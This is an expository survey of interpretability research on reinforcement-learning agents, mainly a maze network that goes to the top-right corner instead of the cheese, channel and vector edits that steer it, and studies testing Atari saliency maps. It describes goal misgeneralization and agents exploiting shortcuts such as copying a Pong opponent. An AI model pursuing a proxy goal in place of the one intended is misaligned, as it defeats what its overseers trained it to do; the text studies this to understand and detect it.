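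Editing mazes by hand gave stronger evidence about path length. When the researchers lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the agent became much less likely to step towards the cheese at the decision square. They measured that first step directly, so the extra chances to stray on a long path cannot explain the drop. Similar edits for straight-line distance were harder to make and gave mixed results. The researchers say in the paper's appendix that they are more cautious about this influence, but they state it without that caveat in the main text.

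One of the researchers, Alexander Turner, had predicted the effect before the project began, and it was the only behavioural experiment he proposed in advance. This makes it somewhat less likely that the researchers picked the result out of 11 measurements after seeing the data. He based the prediction on shard theory, the idea that reward training builds up separate influences on behaviour, each strongest in situations like those where it earned reward. In training, reward had usually followed when the cheese looked close, so he expected cheese that looked close to attract the mouse elsewhere too.

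### Several goals or one

Mini and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing "multiple, context-dependent goals", mainly because a few features of the maze predict which goal it pursues. This rules out an agent that chooses between cheese and corner at random with equal odds. But the agent could still have a single fixed goal or fail to register the cheese, since either could also make its choice depend on distances.

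An agent that wanted only cheese, and valued it less the further away it was, would have no reason to go to the corner instead, because distant cheese is still worth more than nothing. Going to the corner therefore requires a second attraction or a failure to find the cheese. The more serious rival explanation is that the agent follows a single fixed rule, valuing both targets and discounting each by the number of steps needed to reach it.

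Such an agent should be more willing to go for the cheese when the corner is further away. The single-variable results seem to contradict this, since the distance from decision square to corner predicted nothing. But the mazes have no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner always runs through the decision square, and its length is a sum:

$$d(\text{cheese},\text{corner})=d(\text{cheese},\text{decision square})+d(\text{decision square},\text{corner})$$

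In the regression on all six distances, the path from cheese to corner had a positive coefficient. If the distance from the decision square to the cheese stays fixed, a longer path from cheese to corner means that the corner is further from the decision square. A mouse that weighs the steps to both targets would therefore produce a positive coefficient. Adding this distance to the three in the table raised the accuracy to 84.1 per cent, a larger gain than the straight-line distance to the cheese provided.

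The researchers dismissed the positive sign as an artefact because the same distance had a negative sign when used alone. A plausible explanation for the change is that, when used alone, the distance mostly reflects how far the cheese is from its old location, which the other variables in the larger regression already account for. In the first version of the analysis, the distance from the decision square to the corner region also had an odd positive sign. A commenter suggested that if the true relationships are curved, a linear model may need a misleading coefficient to approximate them. The data therefore support the discounting rule more than the researchers allowed, but they don't establish it.

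Other observations are harder to fit to that rule. The researchers show one maze in which the mouse leaves its route to get cheese four squares away, and another in which it ignores cheese only two squares away, near the bottom left. The second detour is shorter and the corner is further away, so a mouse that counted steps should have been more willing to take that detour. The discount used in training is also far too weak to explain the observed effect of path length, because fifty extra steps reduce a target's value by only 5 per cent. The agent would need a much steeper discount of its own.

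A more complicated version of the single rule might still explain the behaviour. The researchers suggested an agent that gains value on every turn for being close to the top right, gains a fixed bonus for the cheese, discounts the future, and does not know that the cheese ends the game. For this agent, cheese near the corner is only a short detour, which would account for the strongest factor in the regression. They doubted that the rule would predict behaviour well in detail, but they did not test it.

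The choice between "two goals" and "one goal with two parts" is partly a choice of words, but the difference matters if the balance between cheese and corner shifts as the mouse moves. A mouse with one fixed set of values that sets off for the cheese should keep going unless it learns something new, and in a fully visible maze there is nothing new to learn. A mouse whose goals depend on its surroundings might set off for the corner, then change its mind when it passes near the cheese. The regression covers only one decision per maze, so it cannot detect such reversals. The researchers suspected that they occur and suggested looking for them in maps of the agent's action probabilities at every square.

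The remaining alternative explanation is that the network fails to properly use information about cheese that is far away or in an unfamiliar place, so the mouse goes to the corner by default. Each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance across the image, so when the mouse and the cheese are far apart, fewer layers are left to work out a route between them. Straight-line distance would then affect where the mouse goes without any change of goal. Some of the network's channels track the cheese wherever it is, but the later layers may still fail to turn its position into a route.

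Before publishing their results, the researchers asked forum readers to predict them. One reader, who said they had heard a little about the results, expected the mouse to head for the top right unless the cheese was within about five squares, measured in a straight line rather than along the path. The reader argued that a convolutional network should easily learn "go to the cheese when it is nearby" in a form that works anywhere on the screen. The prediction was wrong about path length but otherwise close to Turner's. Limits on the network's processing and shard theory both predict an effect of visual closeness, so finding one would not decide between them. The same reader put 10 per cent on a single objective, 40 per cent on several context-dependent goals and 50 per cent on something stranger.

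*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a later study of the same network, describes channels near the end of the network that signal a direction, such as "go right". This mechanism doesn't clearly count as either "several goals" or "one goal". When the "go right" signal was strong at a decision square in a maze with the cheese in its training region, the mouse went right 98 per cent of the time, and the cheese was always to the right. With the cheese outside that region, the mouse still went right 98 per cent of the time, but in 65 per cent of the mazes this took it toward the corner and away from the cheese. The decision squares were closer to the cheese in the training-like mazes, and the comparison does not control for this distance.

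A direction signal of this kind does not indicate what the target is. Training could strengthen it along routes to both the cheese and the corner, because these were nearly always the same routes, and the last layers could use it without distinguishing the two. The study's explanation, offered as a wild guess, is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn about the cheese. Training stopped once the mouse collected the cheese every time, and its earlier tendency to go to the corner remained.

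## Finding and editing a maze network's record of where the cheese is

About halfway through the same network, well before the "go right" channels, Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese's position. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The layer they chose represents the picture as 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations.

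### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The researchers moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it. Channel 55, the first they noticed, has an activation of about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less attracted to the cheese and changed nothing else about its behaviour.

These channels can hold only local information. By this layer, cheese in the middle of the screen can influence only 100 of the 256 activations in each channel, so an activation can depend only on things up to about five cells away. That is roughly eight maze squares, because the 16-by-16 grid covers a maze of up to 25 by 25. If the mouse is further than that from the cheese, the activations at the cheese can't depend on where the mouse is, so they can't yet reflect a choice between the cheese and the corner.

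A channel that moves with the cheese may not influence the mouse, or may influence it by carrying other information, such as the position of the walls. The researchers tested for this by resampling. Suppose mazes A and B have different walls but the cheese is on the same square in both. The researchers run the network on B and store the activations of the 11 channels. They then run it on A, replace the activations of those 11 channels with the stored values, leave the other 117 channels unchanged, and let the remaining layers compute the mouse's move. If the 11 channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, the swap should not change the move. If the cheese in B is on a different square, the mouse in A should behave as if its own cheese were on that square.

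Over 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze lay elsewhere, and in 11 per cent when it lay on the same square. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry some information besides the cheese's location. Even moving the real cheese wouldn't always change the most probable action, so 100 per cent is the wrong standard for judging the 40 per cent. The mouse sometimes heads for the corner wherever the cheese is, and the old and new squares may lie in the same direction.

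The examples fit this explanation. When the stored activations came from a maze with cheese near the top right, the mouse went to that spot. When they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually still went to the top right, much as it often ignores real cheese far from that corner.

An earlier measurement gave weaker results. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random.

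| Channels swapped | Change when the cheese is on the same square | Change when the cheese is anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels show the expected rise from the first column to the second. But even when the cheese was on the same square, where the hypothesis predicts no change, swapping them changed the probabilities more than swapping the random ones did. The researchers suspected that they had picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general. The average also weights every square equally, although the cheese's location can hardly matter in the middle of a corridor. The test at the decision square is therefore more informative.

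### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If the later layers use channel 55 to find the cheese, a false high value in that channel should send the mouse to the wrong place. The researchers set one of the channel's 256 activations to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese, and changed nothing else in the network. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for targets in the upper right and failed completely in some mazes. Also setting the channel's other activations to −0.2 had almost the same effect, so the mouse seems to respond to the single high value and not to the pattern around it.

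To measure success, Mini and colleagues used the normalized path probability. If the path from the start to the target has $n$ steps, the score is

$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}$$

where $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the edited policy takes the correct action at step $i$. Suppose a path has four steps and the mouse takes the right action with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of walking it without a mistake is 0.36, and the fourth root of that is 0.78. Taking the root prevents distant targets from scoring badly just because they are distant.

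The researchers removed the cheese from the mazes and made every open square the target in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, the edit to channel 55 scored 0.647 on average, and a smaller edit of +1.0 in each of the 11 channels scored 0.695. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path to the target. On a ten-step path, 0.647 means a 1.3 per cent chance of walking straight to the target and 0.695 means 2.6 per cent, so editing all 11 channels about doubles the chance. The mouse may also get there after pausing or stepping back.

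The scores also reflect where the mouse would have gone anyway. Squares near the route from the start to the top right score well without any edit, and success falls as the target moves away from that route. To account for this, the researchers edited seven of the channels and divided the resulting score by the score without the edit. The ratio was above 1 at every distance from the route, so the edit helped even when the target was far away from it. One of the researchers guessed on the forum that editing all 11 channels in the largest mazes would bring the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14 per cent of the time.

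Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. The researchers concluded that the network has other cheese-finding circuits they had not identified. That is likely, but the edits themselves may account for some of the gap. Real cheese changes a patch of activations in each channel by amounts the later layers received in training, whereas the edits insert one unusually high number. Resampling avoids this problem because it inserts activations that real cheese produced. Scoring resampled channels by path probability would show how much of the gap comes from circuits outside the 11 channels.

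### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers also edited the whole layer at once. Write $A(m,c,x)$ for its 32,768 activations in maze $m$ with the cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$. With the mouse at its starting square $s$, they ran the network once with the cheese and once without it, and called the difference the cheese vector:

$$v_{\text{cheese}}=A(m,c,s)-A(m,\varnothing,s)$$

They then added a multiple of this vector to the activations at every later step, wherever the mouse had moved:

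$$A'(m,c,x)=A(m,c,x)+\alpha\,v_{\text{cheese}}$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ subtracts the vector. Suppose the activation of channel 55 at the cheese's location is 0.6 with the cheese there and −0.2 without it. The vector's entry for that channel and location is then 0.8, and subtracting it turns 0.6 back into −0.2.

In 100 mazes, the subtraction lowered the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse usually went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent, so the subtraction was not just damaging the network. But adding the cheese vector, with $\alpha=+1$, had almost no effect. The researchers had first thought the vector might represent a general motivation to get cheese, in which case adding it should have made the mouse more eager.

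The vector also depended on where the cheese was. A vector from one maze had no effect in a second maze where the cheese was elsewhere, but it worked in a third that had different walls and the cheese on the same square as in the first. Vectors generally transferred if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

Turner later tried the method on the other maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had predicted with 80 per cent confidence that it would clearly work on at least 7 of 14. It worked on all the agents that ever left their route to get cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the agent trained on a 2-by-2 region and less clean for at least one other.

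### Adding a path to the top right

Turner then looked for a vector that would attract the mouse to the corner. A colleague had noticed that the mouse was more likely to go to the top right when the maze extended further in that direction. Turner therefore took a maze $m$ and made a copy, $m^{+}$, with an extra corridor leading to the extreme top right of the screen. He left the cheese in place, put the mouse at the start and computed

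$$v_{\text{top right}}=A(m^{+},c,s)-A(m,c,s)$$

(The formula printed in the paper by Mini and colleagues reverses the subtraction and removes the cheese from the altered maze. This conflicts with the paper's own illustration and with Turner's description.)

Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to choose the path to the corner. In a maze where it had settled well below the top right region, it now went all the way there. Adding half the vector had a small effect in that maze, and adding twenty times the vector made the mouse move down or left almost everywhere. The effect was usually weaker in smaller mazes. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why.

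The two edits also worked together. When the researchers subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They had thought the edits might interfere, since nobody had trained the network to handle either.

The top-right vector also transferred between mazes, with some failures. In one, Turner took the vector from a very small maze and added it in a large one, and the mouse went to the middle. The game puts small mazes in the centre of the screen and fills the rest with wall, so the top right of a small maze lies near the centre of a large one. The vector therefore seems to have encoded a position on the screen. A general goal of going to the top right should have sent the mouse to that corner of whichever maze it was in.

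### Does the edit change what the mouse wants?

A forum reader asked why the researchers called channel 55 part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues' first answer was that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network that draws the mouse to a target, and that the target's location depends on the cheese if there is any. Changing where the network locates the cheese then counts as changing the motivation. Their second answer was that each channel acts as a "perceptual gate" to a slightly different computation, which favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

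The first answer settles the question by definition, but the reader had a practical reason for asking. Giving a simple mouse a false belief about the cheese sends it to the wrong square. A more capable agent that makes complicated plans might react to a false belief unpredictably, so editing its beliefs would be a poor way to control it. The researchers agreed.

An edit changes what the mouse perceives if the mouse then behaves as it would with a different picture on the screen, and it changes what the mouse wants if the mouse behaves as if the same cheese were worth more or less to it. By this test, the results for both vectors, including the failures that puzzled the researchers, look like changes in perception.

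| Edit | Equivalent change to the picture | Effect on the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Hide the cheese | Mostly ignores the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | Put cheese where there already is cheese | Almost none |
| Add the top-right vector | Open a corridor to the top right | Goes to the corner more often |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Close a corridor that isn't there | Almost none |

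The researchers themselves suggested this explanation for the cheese vector, reasoning that a stronger signal would have little effect on a network that already detects the cheese. They proposed that the network also tracks a "priority" of going to the top-right corner, which the top-right vector raises. The corridor explanation is simpler, because adding the vector with the mouse at its starting square gives exactly the activations that a real corridor would produce. It also explains why subtraction fails. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a maze network with the same tendency towards the top right, and the basic features they identified were walls and pathways.

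The same arithmetic applies to the cheese vector. With the mouse at the start, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the mouse must behave as if there were none. The two could differ only after the mouse has moved. In two of the mazes the researchers show, subtracting the vector and hiding the cheese produced the same behaviour at every position, but in a third they did not. That difference might come from a change in the mouse's motivation, or from an error caused by using a vector computed with the mouse at the start.

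In a similar edit, researchers removed the saw feature from a network trained on CoinRun. *Understanding RL Vision* describes this as blinding the agent to saws, and does not conclude that the agent no longer had the goal of avoiding them.

Some results do support the idea of separate gates. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 attracted the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. An attribution analysis also suggested that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. If all 11 channels only carried the cheese's location to a single decision process, it would be odd for one of them to work only in some places. But this difference arises in the later layers, and an edit at the halfway layer changes the input to the decision process without changing the process itself. This also explains why a redirected mouse sometimes ignores its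 false target, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

This maze can't fully separate wanting from perceiving, because the mouse uses the cheese's location only to go there. A better experiment would train the mouse with a mark on the screen that indicates whether it will earn reward for reaching the cheese or for staying away from it. The researchers would then raise the activation of a cheese-tracking channel at an empty square. If the channel records where the cheese is, the edit should attract the mouse to that square when reaching the cheese is rewarded and repel it when staying away is rewarded. If the channel records attraction, the mouse should go to the square in both cases.

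Another forum reader suggested subtracting the cheese at each layer in turn, a test that needs no new training. Subtracting it from the raw pixels would trivially hide it, and the reader expected the subtraction to keep working in later layers as long as the network was still decoding the picture. The layer where it stopped working would then be where the record of the cheese ends and planning begins. An edit there might change the balance between cheese and corner without hiding either, perhaps in the direction channels near the end of the network.

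### A network with several targets

A network that pursues several kinds of object might have a separate set of channels for each. Researchers later tested this in Heist, the Procgen game with keys, locks and a gem. The agent must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, before it can reach the gem. The researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps, until it won almost every game.

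The researchers then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with a key or the gem in each arm. It could have gone straight to the gem, but in 93 per cent of runs it took the blue key first, as training had required.

To see how the network distinguished the objects, the researchers recorded one walk through a T-shaped maze and, at every step, swapped the object at the end of the arm. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects, with different average strengths. Along the walk, these averages rose and fell almost in parallel, with mean correlations of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in another. The correlations alone are weak evidence of a shared code, because the walls and the agent's position were identical in all four versions and would have produced much of the similarity anyway. The first layer, however, had specialized channels, including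 five that each identified the blue key with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

If the strength of the activations indicates the target, raising or lowering all of them together might change the target. The researchers added the same number to every activation in a late convolutional layer. With +4.8, the agent took the green key first in 94 per cent of runs. With −5.8, it took the red key first in 52 per cent. In an earlier layer, an offset of only +0.3 sent it to the red key in 75 per cent of runs. The agent could still find its way around, but the researchers could not reliably predict which offset would lead to which object.

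Their explanation is a mechanism they call spatial gating. In the late layer, strongly negative activations covered the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. Each time it collected an object, the activations around that object rose towards zero. Over one episode, the average activation of one channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a positive number to the whole layer therefore makes its activations resemble those from later in the game, after the agent has collected the blue key. This doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key, and the researchers say they are unsure about that.

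The researchers tested the mechanism by setting activations to zero in three arms of the cross. The agent always went to the fourth arm, although nothing blocked the others. When they shuffled the objects among the arms, editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of any arm, whatever object was there. This experiment is more convincing than their edits to single channels at single positions, because zero is within the normal range of these activations, while most of the single-channel edits needed values far outside that range.

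The result supports the view that negative activations mark places to visit. It fits less well with the researchers' other description, that negative activations suppress targets the agent should pursue later. Lifting the suppression should then have made an arm more attractive, but the agent avoided it.

A mark for "still to visit" is closer to a goal than a record of where the cheese is, since it depends on what the agent has left to do. But perception could also explain this case. The network's activations are normally near zero for places the agent has finished with, so the edit may make the agent treat an arm as already cleared. The study also covers only one game and one small network, mostly at a single point in training. The contrast with the cheese channels might therefore come from the number of targets or the smaller network.

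### Plans and goals in other games

Researchers have found plans inside a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes channels in the network that represent the movements of boxes. In a 40-by-40 level, the plan's activations faded with distance. When researchers edited the network's weights, the activations travelled further without fading, and the network solved the level. A cheese channel marks a location but contains no route to it, so the edits to the maze network provide no comparable evidence of planning.

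*Searching for Goals* looked for goals in an agent that plays Craftax, a survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a transformer network with about 5 million parameters that processed a series of past observations. The study trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, to predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observations were just as accurate. Using the probes' weights as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

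The study concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The failed steering is some evidence for this, but the comparison of probes is weak evidence. If the next goal is already obvious from the observation, a probe on the network's activations can do little better than a probe on the observation itself. The cheese channels might fail the same comparison, because the cheese is visible in the raw image.

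Changing the weights worked better. The study trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on a single new reward, such as one for killing cows, and penalized large changes to the weights. It then transferred the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, the forum version of the study, describes what it found as "partially-retargetable goal-specific reflexes".

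Unlike adding false cheese to the maze, these edits changed what the agent pursued without putting an object in its view. They may come closer to changing its goal, though the new weights could also have altered how the network processes its observations. Each new target required its own training run, and the study found no single set of weights that could direct the agent to an arbitrary goal.

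## Atari games and whether saliency maps show what an agent attends to

A saliency map marks the parts of an agent's view that matter most for its network's output. It is a quicker way to guess what the agent relies on than searching for the channels that track an object, as researchers had to do with the cheese before they could edit the maze network. Researchers have tried saliency maps mainly on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The agent sees the screen, chooses joystick moves and earns the game's points as reward. In Pong, it moves a paddle to hit a ball past an opponent's paddle. In Breakout, it bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall.

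The Atari experiments suggest that a saliency map alone can't identify the feature that an agent's goal depends on, so researchers still have to build levels where features that occur together in training appear separately.

### Making a map

A gradient map measures how quickly the network's output $f$ changes as each pixel $x_i$ gets brighter, which is $\partial f/\partial x_i$. It is cheap to compute, but a change in single pixels needn't correspond to anything that could happen in the game. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found gradient maps of Atari agents hard to interpret and proposed a perturbation map, which blurs one patch of the picture at a time. Around a point $(i,j)$, they blend the current picture $I_t$ with a blurred copy of it, $A(I_t)$:

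$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot\big(1-M(i,j)\big)+A(I_t)\odot M(i,j)$$

The mask $M(i,j)$ is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. If the point lies on the ball in Pong, the blur makes the ball's position uncertain without adding a new object. The importance of the point is then

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\big\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of raw scores that the actor gives to the possible actions before converting them into probabilities. $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of pictures so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest picture blurred. The researchers repeat the calculation at every fifth pixel. For the critic, they use the squared change in its prediction of future reward.

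The formula can give a higher importance to a blur that leaves the action probabilities unchanged than to one that changes which action the agent prefers. Suppose the raw scores of three actions are 2, 1 and 0. A blur that changes them to 3, 2 and 1 has an importance of 1.5, but the action probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the scores. A blur that changes them to 1, 2 and 0 has an importance of 1, although the agent now prefers a different action. Greydanus and colleagues used raw scores because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

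*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examines object maps along with the other two kinds. To make an object map, a program finds each object, such as a ball or an enemy, by comparing the screen with stored templates. It then paints over the whole object in the background colour and records how much the network's estimate of future reward changes. This comes closer to removing something a person would recognize, but somebody has to decide in advance what the objects are.

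### What a marked region can mean

Suppose a saliency map of a Breakout frame highlights a gap that the agent has made in the wall of bricks. One could conclude that the pixels there affect the network's output, that the network recognizes a gap, or that the agent is trying to send the ball through it, but each conclusion needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
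| The region affects the output | A gradient, perturbation or object map that passes checks on the method |
| The agent uses the concept that a person sees there | Changing that concept in the game and finding that behaviour changes as the claim predicts |
| The agent seeks that thing | Situations where seeking it and seeking something else call for different moves |

The map of the CoinRun critic was a gradient map, so it could support only the claim that the end wall affects the critic's output. Editing activations can help show which concept a network uses, but it was unclear whether the maze edits changed the mouse's goal or only its perception.

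### Agents that read the answer off the screen

The best case for saliency maps comes from agents with a known flaw. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three games. The hints encoded an expert agent's top-ranked move. The researchers trained one set of agents to copy the expert's moves with these hints visible, and a control set to copy them with random values in the same pixels. Neither set learned from reward.

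After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, because the agents trained with real hints responded strongly to the hint pixels.

The maps also helped non-experts. The researchers showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout. Without maps, 15 students thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy, and 11 chose the control agent. After watching the same videos with maps, 8 chose the hint-reading agent and 18 chose the control.

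In this experiment, the researchers had put only one kind of information in the region, so showing that the region affected the output was enough to show what the agent was using. The agent used the hints to choose its next move rather than seeking them. In an ordinary game, nobody knows beforehand what information a network takes from a region, and the same information may be available elsewhere on the screen.

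### Checking the maps

A saliency map might mark sensible-looking objects regardless of what the network has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues devised a check for this, using image classifiers, in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and made the map again each time. A map that hardly changes can't reflect what the network learned, and some methods produced maps that depended only weakly on the weights.

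*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applied the check to five perturbation methods, using agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, with 1,000 screens from each game. Most of the methods depended on the trained weights, but the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues depended little on the weights of the output layer, which converts the network's internal activity into scores for actions.

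The formula suggests why. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the activations just before the output layer, without and with the blur, and let $W$ be the output weights. The importance of a point is then $\tfrac12\lVert W(h-h')\rVert^2$. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and there are $n$ actions, its average value is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert h-h'\rVert^2$$

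Randomizing the output layer therefore mostly rescales the map. A region is bright if blurring it changes the activity in the layer before the output, whether or not that activity favours one action over another. When Huber and colleagues measured the change for the chosen action alone, the maps depended far more on the output weights. Replacing the blur with a black patch made little difference.

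A map can pass this check and still rank the pixels incorrectly. To test the ranking, the researchers covered the whole screen and uncovered it about 1 per cent at a time, starting with the pixels the map marked as most important. If the ranking is right, the network's output should recover quickly. The table shows how quickly the predicted future reward of the chosen action recovered in Ms. Pac-Man. Higher numbers mean a faster recovery.

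| Order of uncovering | Covered parts black | Covered parts random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Map made with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Map made by blurring | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random order | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The perturbation map made with black patches did very well when the test also covered parts of the screen in black, but worse than a random order when the test covered them with noise. Making the map with grey patches instead raised the score with noise from 0.54 to 2.98 and lowered the score with black to about the level of a random order. The results varied a lot between screens, and no method did well on every version of the test. A perturbation map therefore seems to show how sensitive the network is to one particular way of hiding parts of the screen.

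Four of the five methods also regularly marked the score displayed on the screen. The fifth, SARFA, isolates the effect on the chosen action relative to the other actions, and it didn't mark the score in any map the researchers looked at. The score shows how well the game is going, which matters for predicting reward but may matter much less for choosing the next move. The actor and critic in CoinRun differed in a similar way.

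### Testing claims inside the game

Researchers have rarely tested the conclusions they draw from saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used the maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an experiment to test it. Some would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

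One of the three exceptions concerned a Ms. Pac-Man agent whose maps suggested that it had memorized positions. The researchers put an extra pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and continued its usual moves.

Atrey and colleagues turned this kind of test into a procedure. A claim must name the concept that the map marks, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the resulting behaviour. The researcher then changes the concept in the game and checks whether the agent and its map respond as predicted. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The altered screens are therefore ones the game can draw, unlike a screen with a blurred patch. They trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with an actor-critic method and made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps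 for the agents.

#### The Breakout tunnel

Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and destroys many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues saw their critic's saliency map highlight the tunnel's location and continue to highlight it while the agent dug. This seems to show that the agent has learned to recognize tunnels and aim at them.

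If so, the map should mark a tunnel wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the pattern of bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when they shifted it left and more salient when they shifted it right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original saliency pattern still didn't return, and it didn't return when they mirrored the bricks, alone or together with the ball and paddle. They concluded that the saliency depended on the tunnel's location as well as the tunnel itself.

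This is good evidence against a general tunnel detector, but weaker evidence about what the agent was trying to do, because the experiment measured whether the saliency map changed, not where the agent sent the ball. The agent might aim at tunnels only on the side where it usually digs them, just as a CoinRun network might respond to coins only in the part of the image where they appeared in training. Counting how often the ball went through the moved tunnel would have tested the claim more directly.

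#### The Amidar score

In Amidar, the player must cover every path of a maze while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps nearly always marked the player, but often marked the displayed score just as strongly. Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have learned which move to make at each score. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples.

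| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between change in reward and change in saliency |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Replaced by a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Fixed at one number for the whole game | 0.041 |
| Started at 3,000 and counted down | 0.119 |

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, some more than others, usually because the agent died early. But the saliency of the score changed over time almost as it did in the unaltered game. The correlations in the table, which are for object maps, are weak, and even the largest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation.

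According to the paper's main text, all but one of these correlations are statistically insignificant, but by the p-values in its appendix, only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. Part of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled early deaths. When an agent died early, they set saliency to zero and kept the reward at its last value for the remaining steps, so the death changed both measures.

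Changing the score changed the agent's play, so the map correctly showed that the score affected the network. But the score was about equally salient whether changing it did little harm or a lot, so the map couldn't show how the agent used the score. This mismatch between the map and behaviour also weakens the Breakout experiment, because the map may also change when behaviour doesn't.

A third test examined the impression that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, object maps showed no consistent relation between saliency and distance across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, distance had almost no effect on saliency, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039. Perturbation maps showed weak correlations in the expected direction during ordinary play, from −0.19 to −0.32 (reported in the appendix). These mostly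 disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, so something other than distance probably produced them.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent

Greydanus and colleagues had also made saliency maps of a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and had overfitted to this particular opponent, but they did not test this by changing the opponent. The unmarked ball is weak evidence for this, because the agent had a memory and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent could still work out the ball's path from earlier frames.

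*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) identified more specifically what an agent relied on, using agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. A program calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, a small network learns to choose actions from them, and the researchers convert the network into a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and made little use of the ball.

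In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues had an agent play randomly for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent that copies its opponent's height is therefore nearly always in the right place. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make it a less reliable guide than the paddle.

To test whether ordinary image-based agents had the same dependence, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. These agents had averaged 16.4 points in the normal game, but their scores now fell to the level of random play, which is −20.7. The agents that used decision trees failed too. Yet the saliency maps of the image-based agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that understands the game.

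The saliency maps correctly marked the ball and both paddles. The agent might use the ball to judge when it will arrive and the opponent's paddle to judge how high the ball will be. But the maps didn't show that the agent couldn't play using only the ball and its own paddle. Anyone who expected the agent to watch the ball would have taken the maps as confirmation.

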